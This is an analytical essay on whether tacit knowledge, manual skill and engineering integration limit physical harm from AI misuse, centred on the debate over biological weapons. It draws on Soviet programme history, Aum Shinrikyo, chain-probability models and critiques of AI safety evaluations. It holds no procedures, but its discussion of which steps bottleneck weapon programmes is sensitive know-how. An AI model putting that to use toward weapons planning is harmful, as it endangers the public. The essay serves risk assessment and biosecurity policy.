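# How Far Physical Skill, Hardware and Engineering Limit Harm from AI Misuse

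## The steps between information and physical harm

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses a similar definition, which excludes accidents and incompetence. Some misuse happens entirely on a computer. For example, a fraudster whose language model writes convincing emails needs little else. Physical harm to people or buildings takes more steps, because an AI system produces text, images, coordinates or code, and someone still has to turn these into something that works. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of designing new toxins, which becomes a problem only when someone can also produce and distribute them.

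AI systems now answer expert questions across most of science, pick out objects in video and write the software that controls machines. If such a system supplies the information or the targeting, what else does a person need to cause physical harm? *Tacit Knowledge*, a Second Thoughts essay on biological risk, says that AI changes the risk a great deal if the hard part is finding information, but less, at least for now, if the hard part is carrying out physical procedures that depend on feel, judgement and years of practice. Most of the disagreement is about which part is hard, and for whom.

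### What a misuse threat model contains

A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and what could stop them. Analysts borrowed the practice from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice at the large AI developers that make up the Forum, describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask where AI might have helped, or start from something a model can do and trace how it could lead to harm. Good work usually combines both. Either way, analysts have to name the actor, because a highly skilled group and a novice (someone with little or no hands-on experience of the task) get stuck at different steps.

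*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) also proposes using threat models to identify which measurable abilities of an AI system could serve as proxies for real danger. Developers' capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which their safety policies require stronger safeguards, depend on the same reasoning. If a threat model misdescribes the steps from information to physical harm, test scores may greatly overstate or understate the danger.

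*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a scenario as a "logically ordered chain of events" leading from a hazard to a harm. For physical harm, the chain has six general stages. Someone forms an intention, plans by settling on an aim and finding out what it would take, acquires materials, equipment and perhaps helpers, makes something, tests it, and uses it. Real projects rarely go straight through these stages, because a failed test sends people back to making the thing or acquiring what they need.

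Planning depends mostly on information, so AI helps with it first and most clearly. Authorities can intervene at any step, and they often target steps other than access to information. Anderljung and Hazell point out, for example, that export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention restrict access to chemicals much more than access to information about them.

### Knowledge, integration and friction

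Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on as text, figures or code, such as a bread recipe or the torque table in a car manual. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by practice or by working beside someone who has it. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. The standard example is riding a bicycle, since few riders can explain how they do it.

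The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates three things that the one term had covered:

- Relational tacit knowledge stays unwritten for no deep reason. Somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the learner needs to hear.
- Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body, as manual technique does. A baker can feel when dough has had enough kneading and may have no rule to offer.
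- Collective tacit knowledge is a shared social sense of what will do, such as how lopsided a loaf can be before customers refuse it.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins argues that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge, but that nobody can foresee how to spell out the collective kind. All three feel the same to a learner, who in each case has to find somebody who knows. Collins's first published paper, in 1974, was about scientists learning to build a new type of laser, and he later concluded that much of what they had to learn from one another was merely relational. Some tacit knowledge can therefore be written down, and an AI system trained on a great deal of shop talk could plausibly supply a fair amount of the relational kind. Whether it could also improve a person's manual skill is a separate question.

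Writers on biosecurity classify tacit knowledge slightly differently. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak distinguish weak, somatic and communal tacit knowledge, and their "weak" is close to Collins's "relational". Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team or organisation rather than to any one member. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (*Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, observes that when a team breaks up, each member keeps a personal share of the knowledge, but the communal part tends to disappear. A restaurant kitchen that loses half its cooks in a month has this problem even if every recipe is on file. Collins's collective knowledge is broader because it belongs to a whole society, so a newly hired cook already has it.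 Revill and Jefferson call the entire concept of tacit knowledge "somewhat slippery" and argue that information technology has already eroded parts of it. There is disagreement about how hard the rest is to acquire.

Physical tasks require more than knowledge. When a garage fits a replacement gearbox to an old car, the manual provides explicit knowledge, and the mechanic uses somatic knowledge to sense that a thread is about to strip. If the gearbox runs well on the bench and the engine runs well in the car, but they judder together, the problem is system integration, the work of making separately sound parts, stages or specialists function as a whole. If the supplier sends the wrong gasket and a rusted bolt delays the work by an afternoon, the problem is engineering friction, which is the delay, expense and failure that come from faulty parts, local conditions, testing and repair. Experts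 face friction too, though usually less.

If a garage has one lift and four cars waiting, the lift is the binding constraint, the step that currently limits the whole process. A better manual or a faster mechanic changes little until the lift is free. Once the owner buys a second lift, something else becomes the binding constraint, so the bottleneck can change over time.

Moving a process to a new site tends to expose all of these problems at once. If a bakery sends its exact recipe to a second plant where the water, flour and ovens differ, the bread can come out wrong even though the recipe is correct. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that this is normal for technical documents, because they describe what worked in one place and people elsewhere have to adapt them to their own equipment and skills.

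Baking also shows why it is too simple to say that a machine "captures" skill. The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi had claimed that the designers of a home bread maker built a master baker's tacit knowledge into the machine and its manual. Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without one. They found that the machine mimics only a few of the baker's actions and that the people around it supply the rest. The owner gets a loaf even though the machine never acquired the baker's skill. A skill barrier can therefore shrink without anyone learning the skill, provided that other people have set up the right surroundings.

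### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, every one of them has to succeed, and success at one has no bearing on success at another. If step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the chance that the whole succeeds is the product:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Safety engineers have reasoned this way for half a century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts broke a nuclear accident down into smaller events and gave each a probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies the same multiplication of probabilities to AI misuse, with cyberattacks as the test case.

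Economists know the form from Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of other components. Kremer writes expected output as

$$E(y) = k^{a}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB$$

where $k$ is capital, the exponent $a$ governs how much extra capital adds, $n$ is the number of tasks, $B$ is output per worker with one unit of capital when everything goes perfectly, and $q_i$ is the share of the product's value that survives worker $i$'s handling of it. Within one chain, quantity cannot replace quality: two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one.

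Suppose a task has ten steps and a person has a 0.8 chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. If an AI system raises the chance to 0.95 for five of the steps, the overall chance rises to about 0.25. That difference is uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with AI compared with the same person using other available resources, such as a search engine. The overall chance has more than doubled, but the person still fails about three times in four, and people can easily quote whichever of these facts suits their argument.

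Small differences in skill also compound. Kremer cites a study of early twentieth-century cotton mills, which used the same equipment all over the world. One New England worker did as much as 2.3 German or nearly six Indian workers. Kremer doubts that individual skill could vary by so much, and shows that small differences can produce a large gap when they are multiplied across steps. Over ten steps, a skill level of 0.95 per step produces more than five times as much as a level of 0.8.

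If one of the ten steps has a 0.05 probability of success, the overall probability cannot exceed 0.05, even if the other nine steps are certain. With the other nine at 0.8, it is about 0.007, and raising them all to 0.95 brings it only to about 0.03. That is still nearly a fivefold increase, since a 10 per cent relative gain at any step raises the overall probability by 10 per cent. But the weak step has far more room to improve, because it could rise twentyfold, while a step at 0.8 can rise by a quarter at most.

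If an actor can retry a step, the chance of at least one success in $m$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^m$, where $p$ is the chance of success on each try. Ten tries raise the chance of passing the 0.05 step to about 0.40, and the upper limit on the overall chance of success rises with it. Murray and colleagues use the same expression for alternative paths to one goal.

Being able to test each step also makes retries more useful. In a variant of Kremer's model, workers check a product between stages and stop working on bad ones. In the earlier example of ten steps that each have a 0.8 chance of success, a second try at the whole chain raises the overall chance from 0.11 to 0.20. A second try at each step raises it to 0.66 if failures are visible at once.

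### Where the arithmetic misleads

Steps are rarely independent, because the same people carry out many of them. If half of those who attempt a ten-step task are competent, with a 0.95 chance of success at each step, and the other half have a 0.65 chance, the average chance per step is 0.8. Multiplying that average across ten steps gives 0.11. The actual success rate for the whole task is about 0.31, nearly three times as high, and almost all of it comes from the competent half. Someone who has completed nine steps is very likely competent, so their chance of completing the tenth is about 0.94.

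Multiplying the probabilities of the steps still gives the exact probability of overall success if each one is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for such conditional estimates, but leave out some dependencies for practical reasons. Jackson and colleagues warn that simpler models often treat the variables as independent anyway. Kremer's theory predicts that skilled people will cluster in the same organisations, because employers with good people in most posts will pay the most for a good person in the last one. Relying on one AI system at every step also makes the steps dependent, because the system's mistakes can affect all of them.

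Tries are not independent either, and assuming that they are can make the estimate too high or too low. The table uses a success probability of 0.05 for the step and allows up to ten tries under four assumptions.

| Assumption about repeated tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Each try is independent | 0.40 |
| One person in twenty can do the step every time, and the rest never can | 0.05 |
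| Each failure teaches enough to add 0.05 to the next try | 0.97 |
| Each failure carries a 10 per cent risk of discovery, which ends the effort | 0.27 |

People who can see why an attempt failed gain far more from trying again than the formula allows, while those who can't may repeat the same mistake ten times. Each try also uses up money and materials. In the last row, even unlimited tries would raise the chance of success to only about 0.34, because the person is usually discovered before succeeding.

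AI help with one step can also improve how well a person does the others. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, models a worker with a fixed amount of time who hands some tasks to a machine and concentrates on the rest. If planning takes an afternoon instead of a month, the rest of the month is available for practice. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), another study of ordinary workplaces, the gains from automating a step depend on whether neighbouring steps can be automated with it, and they arrive only once AI quality crosses a threshold. A long period in which AI help makes little difference is therefore weak evidence that this will continue.

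The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. Splitting one of the ten steps in two and giving each half a probability of 0.8 lowers the estimate from 0.11 to 0.09, although nothing in the world has changed. An analyst who lists thirty obstacles can make almost anything look impossible. Murray and colleagues guard against this by leaving out steps that are helpful but not necessary and steps whose failures an earlier step already covers. They also acknowledge that their model omits paths to success that nobody thought of, which lowers the estimate.

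Finally, the chain gives only the chance that one attempt succeeds. To estimate risk, Murray and colleagues multiply that chance by the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year and the damage from each success. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), uses "efficacy uplift" for a higher chance of success per attack and "volume uplift" for more attacks. Doubling the number of attempts raises the expected number of successes as much as doubling the chance that each one succeeds. Success is also a matter of degree, since a botched attempt at harm can still hurt people. Kremer's $q$ allows for this, because it is the same whether a worker ruins one item in twenty or reduces the value of every item by a twentieth.

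Researchers disagree about how much protection the physical steps give. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others hold that tacit knowledge and system integration remain the main barrier, so better information alone changes little. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, hold that this barrier is overstated because beginners can pick up basic practical skills faster than sceptics think. A third view is that the barrier depends on the actor, and that AI help too limited for a lone novice may be all that a trained and equipped group lacks.

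## The case that skill and integration remain the main barrier

The debate about AI and weapons continues an older one about "de-skilling", the idea that a new technology lets less expert people do what once took experts. In her 2026 article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces such warnings about biological weapons back to the 1980s. Officials and analysts have since repeated them about DNA synthesis, synthetic biology (a field that tries to make living things easier to engineer), the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. She argues that people in the programmes historians can examine got stuck on building know-how and on making borrowed methods and separate stages work together locally, and that access to technology was seldom the main obstacle.

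Synthetic biologists did much to encourage the warnings. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) quotes two political scientists who described the field as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". A companion paper, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014), describes a workshop the same three researchers held in London that year. Some biologists there promised that engineering methods would remove the need for craft skill. This alarmed the biosecurity experts, and other biologists replied that the work would still need teams and large infrastructure. One of them pointed out that aircraft consist of well-understood parts, yet few ordinary people could build one and fly it. On this reading, de-skilling replaces a few craftsmen with an organised process that involves many skilled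 people.

Specialists disagreed about the facts as well as the word. Drew Endy, a founder of synthetic biology, asked Marris on Twitter what fraction of the student teams in a yearly genetic engineering competition could reconstruct a virus if the rules changed. She answered that none could, and he called that wishful thinking. He also complained that the public confuses a pathogen with a weapon. Much of the argument below depends on the difference between the two.

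### The argument in five premises

The fullest version is that of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book that draws on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. Kathleen Vogel, her collaborator on those interviews, holds a similar view. So, with some reservations, do Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*. Their shared case has five premises:

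1. Written instructions omit part of what their authors know.
2. Users have to adapt the instructions to each new site.
3. Individuals and teams hold the missing know-how between them, and no single person has all of it.
4. Each stage of the work needs different skills, and someone has to make the stages fit together.
5. Secrecy, which an illegal project cannot do without, gets in the way of learning.

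If all five are true, better information alone changes little, whether it comes from a journal or from a chatbot.

### Instructions and the places they go

A published method is very short compared with the work behind it. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a debate with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about her book, Philip Egert cites her example of an influenza study that had caused public alarm about bioterrorism. The scientists spent ten years preparing the experiment and four more carrying it out, but their article was only eight pages long. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not suggest that scientists who publish such papers are hiding things, since they may not know that what they left out matters.

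Her main historical case is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which scientists at an institute in Russia had designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was to produce. The plant received extensive protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant, its people and the local conditions then took three more years of experiment. The transfer took five years, and the result differed from the weapon designed in Russia. By the Georgetown article's account, more than half of the delay came after the designers had arrived, so better documents could not have removed that part.

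In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel also studied a former production plant in Kazakhstan and concluded that a militarily useful weapon takes more than money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure. Her best-known civilian example is a 2002 experiment in which university researchers synthesised a virus. One stage depended on craft technique, but Jefferson and colleagues note that the published protocols did not indicate this. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a visiting researcher who spent about a year in the New York laboratory learning that technique. He mastered it there but could not repeat it after returning home to Belgium, and nobody was certain why.

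### Teams, stages and secrecy

Tucker (2011), a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, observed that personal tacit knowledge tends to decay unless people practise it regularly and pass it on. Communal tacit knowledge is lost when the team breaks up.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their institutes so that they would not take their skills to other countries. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that she at first thought this sensible. After studying the facilities one by one, she decided that the policy suited places where individuals held the important knowledge, but that it kept whole teams in practice where they held that knowledge collectively.

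Marris and colleagues stress that the research, production and testing stages of a programme each need their own people and division of labour, and that work does not flow smoothly from one stage to the next. An agent can also fail at an intermediate stage after succeeding at every earlier one, as happened in both the American and Soviet programmes despite their resources.

Even insiders can easily forget how much knowledge the work requires. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts asking former weapons scientists from both countries whether terrorists could do what they had done. At first they said yes, of course. She then asked them to go through the work from beginning to end. At each stage they thought of something else a terrorist would have to know, and by the end they were much less sure. The method has a weakness, though, because listing every step can make even a simple task look hard.

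Equipment can be useless without the right people. In the same interview, she recalls that Libya and Iraq both obtained centrifuges for enriching uranium but left them in their delivery crates because nobody there knew how to use them.

Secrecy makes each of these problems worse. A hidden programme keeps its staff apart, so someone stuck on a problem may never meet the colleague who has solved it. Its leaders also choose staff they trust not to talk. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and in South Africa a dentist ran one of the facilities. Soviet staff worked under fear and political interference and often falsified results, as Alex Spelling notes in his review for the roundtable. The Soviet programme expanded enormously during its last two decades, after the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had made it illegal. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, it still failed in that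 period to produce the genetically engineered weapons it sought.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, is the standard non-state case. Abi Olvera writes in her Second Thoughts essay that it had about $1 billion and specialists including doctors, engineers and microbiologists. The cult released what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo and harmed nobody. Olvera blames mistakes at several stages, each of which might have looked correct on paper. The cult lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for fear of discovery.

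The sources disagree about how much expertise the cult's members had. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the Hear This Idea podcast that those who worked on biological weapons had no relevant expertise. If she is right, the case shows that unqualified people failed, which few would dispute, and is little evidence about qualified ones. If Olvera is right that they had trained in a neighbouring field, it shows that such training does not carry over, which is a much stronger result. A reader of Olvera's essay who has worked with DNA offered a third explanation, "freakish incompetence", and doubted that it would recur. With three competing explanations, this one failed programme is weak evidence for a general rule. The cult was also dangerous despite its poor organisation, and in 1995 it killed people on the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent.

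Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who holds this position, concludes that governments should concentrate on disrupting how weapons programmes acquire expertise and integrate the stages of their work. She would rather strengthen export controls and inspections than start by regulating each new technology. Inspections can set back a secret programme even when they find nothing, because people stop work, move equipment and destroy records. She also thinks that exaggerating how easy biological weapons are to make does harm. Her book quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, as saying that his organisation became interested in them because its enemies kept repeating how simple they were to make.

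### The same argument about nuclear weapons

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar case about nuclear weapons in 1995, using the historical record and the recollections of designers. They wrote in The Independent that the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected that producing the nuclear material would be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

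MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped designing and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them later would have to reinvent a good deal. This happened on a small scale in the United States in the early 2000s, when the government tried to resume production of a material for its Trident warheads. Specialists had retired and their skills had been lost, which caused delays and extra cost. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

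The nuclear case supports the claim that clever people underestimate engineering, but it also limits how far that claim can be taken. Los Alamos went from its opening to a successful test in a little over two years, with no earlier bomb-makers to learn from. Given enough talent and money, an organisation can create the tacit knowledge it lacks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts the general point in her reply to the roundtable, where she wrote that biological weapons are "not unfeasible", since two countries produced them, and that something unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another. The difficulty therefore depends on how much time, people and organisation an actor has.

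### How well the premises hold

Almost everyone accepts that instructions are incomplete, but people disagree about how long the missing skills take to learn. Some of the evidence for a high barrier is weaker than it first appears. Jefferson and colleagues cite amateur biologists in Manchester who said they took weeks to learn proper technique with a basic laboratory tool, but a delay of weeks is much less of a barrier than one of years. They give a better example of a student who joined a competition team hoping to do laboratory work and gave up after a few weeks because the project was too short for him to learn the basics. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, agree with Jia and colleagues that sceptics overrate the importance of tacit knowledge.

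Revill and Jefferson partly accept the objection that information technology is eroding tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that analysts who expect AI to complete the erosion have defined tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that people could write down if they tried. One of her own examples, from civilian physics, gives some support to both sides. Western laboratories refused to believe certain Soviet measurements until a Soviet scientist visited Britain and showed his colleagues how he made them. The trick was simple enough to explain in a sentence, but the British still needed about a year of practice to match his results.

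Scale is a more serious difficulty. Stepnogorsk was an industrial plant trying to meet a military specification, which a small group would not attempt. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who admired the book, complained in the roundtable that it never clearly defines success. He pointed to the anthrax that escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, which might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. The Soviet programme was then still years from producing its intended weapon. He added that South Africa's programme, classed as a failure in the book, had done its main assigned task of supplying weapons for assassinations.

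Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Sverdlovsk was an accident, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. She defines a working weapon as one that causes mass casualties when delivered. She had left out a religious cult's 1984 salmonella attack in Oregon because it caused only local contamination. Her definition is consistent, but it limits the historical evidence and the five premises to mass-casualty weapons. The conclusion does not automatically apply to a threat model for a smaller attack.

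The book covers five programmes, and by its author's count two of them produced weapons. But the sample omits secret efforts that never came to light, as well as efforts whose members gave up in the first month. These two omissions would bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The known cases may also share a fault, bad management, that the next one lacks. Her interviewer at Hear This Idea suggested that dictators and cults tend to manage badly, and wondered what would happen if one managed well. She answered that secrecy pushes any leader to value loyalty above competence. That is plausible, but the Soviet programme had nearly every organisational fault on her list and still produced weapons in quantity. She explains that some directors and officials worked around the system, although their gains did not spread. If so, organisation can vary a good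 deal within a secret programme, and the faults are likely but not inevitable. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, thought the Soviet effort so dysfunctional that its failure to exploit genetic engineering was a poor test of the technology.

The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, only partly support the argument. Investigators attributed them to Bruce Ivins, a professional biologist who worked for the Department of Defense. Marris and colleagues use the case to show that policy focuses too much on amateurs and too little on insiders, and it does support the view that skill matters. It is harder to reconcile with the premise that no single person holds enough of the know-how, unless one counts the institution where he worked as part of what he had to draw on.

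None of these programmes had an adviser that could answer questions at any hour. This is the largest difference between these past programmes and the present, because the visiting designers at Stepnogorsk filled gaps as they appeared, which is some of what people now hope or fear a chatbot will do. Analysts at the Belfer Center say that language models can already help users troubleshoot and can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire.

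Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives two main replies in the Georgetown article. The first is that a novice cannot judge whether an AI's advice is right, and experiments have found critical errors in AI-written protocols that a non-expert would miss. The second is that even flawless advice adds only explicit knowledge. It does not give anyone manual skill or a sense of what local conditions require, and experts who can judge the advice still have to check it in the laboratory.

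The reply about judgement is strong while models make frequent mistakes, but it weakens as they improve, because people can rely on good decisions they cannot assess, as airline passengers do with a pilot's. The reply about manual skill and local conditions should last longer, because it does not depend on the advice being wrong. It concerns how much practice people need when they have a good coach, which experiments can test. The first randomised trial with novices in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle living or liquid samples) found no significant uplift, according to the magazine report *Bio hazards* (2026).

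These premises support the claim that information is not enough, but they give weaker support to the conclusion that more of it changes little. When an attack requires several steps, help with one is negligible only if another remains close to impossible. That may well be the case for a lone beginner, but it is much less likely for a trained group. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more careful on this point than some summaries of her work suggest. She told Hear This Idea that she could not say AI would never contribute to a biological weapon. She complained that discussion of each new technology goes from zero to a hundred, when analysts should ask whether it helps by half a per cent or by ten, and she agreed that ten would be a lot.

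## The case that the skill barrier is overstated

Jia and colleagues, a group at SecureBio with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, think there are several answers to how long it takes to learn laboratory work, and that people who talk of a "tacit knowledge barrier" treat the question as having only one. Brent and McKelvey, writing for the American research organisation RAND, go further. They doubt that making biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge in the way assumed in most safety assessments, because they think words can convey most of the guidance that matters.

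Both groups conclude that the barrier is lower than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes, but for reasons that don't depend on each other. The SecureBio group accepts that some of the skill is manual but argues that people learn the basics quickly. Brent and McKelvey argue that much of the knowledge people call tacit can be put into words.

### A spectrum of skills

Jia and colleagues rank laboratory skills by how long they take to acquire.

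| Skill | Time to acquire it |
|---|---|
| Manual technique | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order, on time and without missing a step | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to different equipment, scale, organisms or local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

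At the easy end, practice mostly lowers the error rate. At the hard end is expert judgement, which the authors suspect is often the real subject of the academic literature on tacit knowledge. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, since it usually takes years of practice and access to mentors. But they object to using one term for the whole range, because it makes the easy skills seem harder than they are. Treating boiling an egg and running a restaurant as a single skill would give a similarly misleading idea of how hard it is to cook.

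They also distinguish how hard a skill is to learn from whether a harmful project needs it. Some physical skills can be learned fairly quickly with practice, and some expert judgement may be very hard to acquire but unnecessary for a dangerous outcome.

The older evidence fits this table surprisingly well. Soviet scientists needed three years to adapt their anthrax process to the plant at Stepnogorsk, even with its designers on site, which roughly matches the time in the fourth row. The two camps disagree about which of these skills a given project needs, which a table of learning times cannot settle, but they may disagree little about how long each skill takes to learn.

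These times are estimates. People who have trained beginners are well placed to make them, but experts also forget what they once had to learn, as the former weapons scientists did when Ben Ouagrham-Gormley first asked them whether terrorists could repeat their work. The figure that matters most for a secret project is "weeks without" supervision, which laboratory scientists have probably had the least chance to observe because the beginners they see are supervised. The Second Thoughts essay takes the opposite view, that the same skills come from hands-on mentorship.

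Jia and colleagues add two qualifications, which Turner (2026) reproduces in *October 2026 links*. First, competence does not mean perfection, and a non-expert with imperfect technique may still get usable results. This strengthens their case, because a beginner who needs only to be adequate has less to learn than one who has to match a professional. Second, they object to treating inexperience as a categorical barrier, but they do not claim that anyone who picks up basic laboratory skills is then ready to develop a weapon.

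### How many people have the basic skills

Jia and colleagues argue that the easier skills are within ordinary reach because so many people have them. Hundreds of thousands do laboratory work as part of a job or a course. They cite 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in the United States in a single year. The official source, NCES's *Undergraduate Degree Fields* (2024), gives this as the number of bachelor's degrees in 2021–22, about one in fifteen of all bachelor's degrees awarded. They also mention the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a yearly genetic engineering competition, and amateurs, some of them teenagers, who work in community laboratories or at home.

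These figures show that basic skill is common, but they are weaker evidence that a person can acquire it alone. Some biology graduates spend little time at a laboratory bench, and those who spend more have teachers and working equipment. iGEM students have help too. CIBSS, a research centre at the University of Freiburg, reports that its 2025 team of 11 members travelled to the final with five advisers and two principal investigators, the senior scientists who lead research groups. This is only one team, but that much supervision is far from self-teaching. The amateurs are closer to the case of a person learning alone, but there are far fewer of them, and people who succeed at a home experiment are more likely to write about it than those who give up.

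The numbers can also be used to test whether a lack of basic skill is what prevents attacks. At the 2021–22 rate, American universities award about 1.3 million of these degrees in a decade. If even a tenth of the graduates are competent at a bench, that is well over 100,000 people for whom the first rows of the table are no obstacle. Attacks are still very rare, so something else must be holding nearly all of these people back.

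The most obvious possible explanation is that they don't want to hurt anyone. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that intent is an important barrier, but that low intent is not zero intent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation is the difficulty of the work in the harder rows of the table and of everything that comes after the laboratory. The rarity of attacks is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is right.

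In another passage that Turner quotes, the SecureBio authors say that, historically, laboratory skills were not the bottleneck for novices who tried to make biological weapons. This undermines the idea that inexperience protected the public in those cases. It also weakens the worry about AI teaching laboratory skills, because teaching those novices such skills would have changed little. Moulange replies that AI could now help with some of the kinds of mistakes on the public record. If he is right, the uplift would come mainly from better decisions, and manual skill would matter less to both sides of the argument.

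According to Turner's review of their paper, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), Brent and McKelvey also argue that AI guidance increases the number of people who could carry out complicated biological work. A rough calculation shows that this could matter even if each newcomer is unlikely to succeed. The United States has about 260 million adults, 200 times the number of biology degrees awarded in a decade. Suppose one adult in a million wanted to cause mass harm, and training had no bearing on intent. The graduates would then include one or two such people, and the whole country about 260. If each of the 260 were a hundred times less likely to succeed than a graduate, together they would still roughly triple the risk. If they were ten thousand times less likely, they would add almost nothing. The added risk therefore depends heavily on how much less capable the newcomers are, which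 cannot be worked out from the number of trained people.

### The argument against current safety assessments

Brent and McKelvey think the assessments that developers and others use to decide whether an AI model is dangerous create a false sense of security, for two reasons. Assessors assume that a weapon requires tacit knowledge, so they are reassured that a model can supply only words. They also rely on inadequate benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for measuring what a model can do. In an earlier version of the paper, from June 2025, Brent and McKelvey specify that these benchmarks overlook the help a model gives to both skilled people and non-experts.

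People who think the skill barrier is overstated dispute conclusions like those of *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). This review found that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access. It added that information is only one part of what an attack requires, and that someone must also produce and release something physical to cause harm.

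Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily articulate. So, as Turner puts it, such knowledge is no longer tacit once you can express it in words. Brent and McKelvey then divide the supposed barrier into separate capabilities, which they call "elements of success" and which include acquiring materials and performing technical procedures. They ask whether an AI model could give guidance on each. They also question three models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory task and judge the guidance accurate.

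Brent and McKelvey's argument depends heavily on how they define tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint about narrow definitions applies to theirs, and she adds in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs that people who work side by side also pass on habits that neither is aware of. In Collins's terms, the argument is strong for relational tacit knowledge, which could be written down but hasn't been, and much weaker for somatic tacit knowledge, which is held in the body.

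Developers' own tests support the claim that AI can supply relational tacit knowledge, which could be written down but is hard to find. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". Its questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who does not work in the field or has no hands-on experience. Every model in the comparison beat 63 per cent, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, though none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. But the answers to a multiple-choice test must be written down, so it leaves out knowledge that is hard to put into words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rightly says only that AI systems can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge.

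Physical skill is different, because reading a description of it is not enough to acquire it. Someone could divide riding a bicycle into balancing, steering and pedalling and explain each well, but a learner who had read all three explanations would still fall off. Learning to stay on might take an afternoon or a year, and SecureBio tries to estimate how long such learning takes. Brent and McKelvey need something like those estimates to complete their argument.

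The evidence from the first large trial with novices is also mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants with and without AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the view that people learn technique better by watching than by reading. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the novices' only obstacle.

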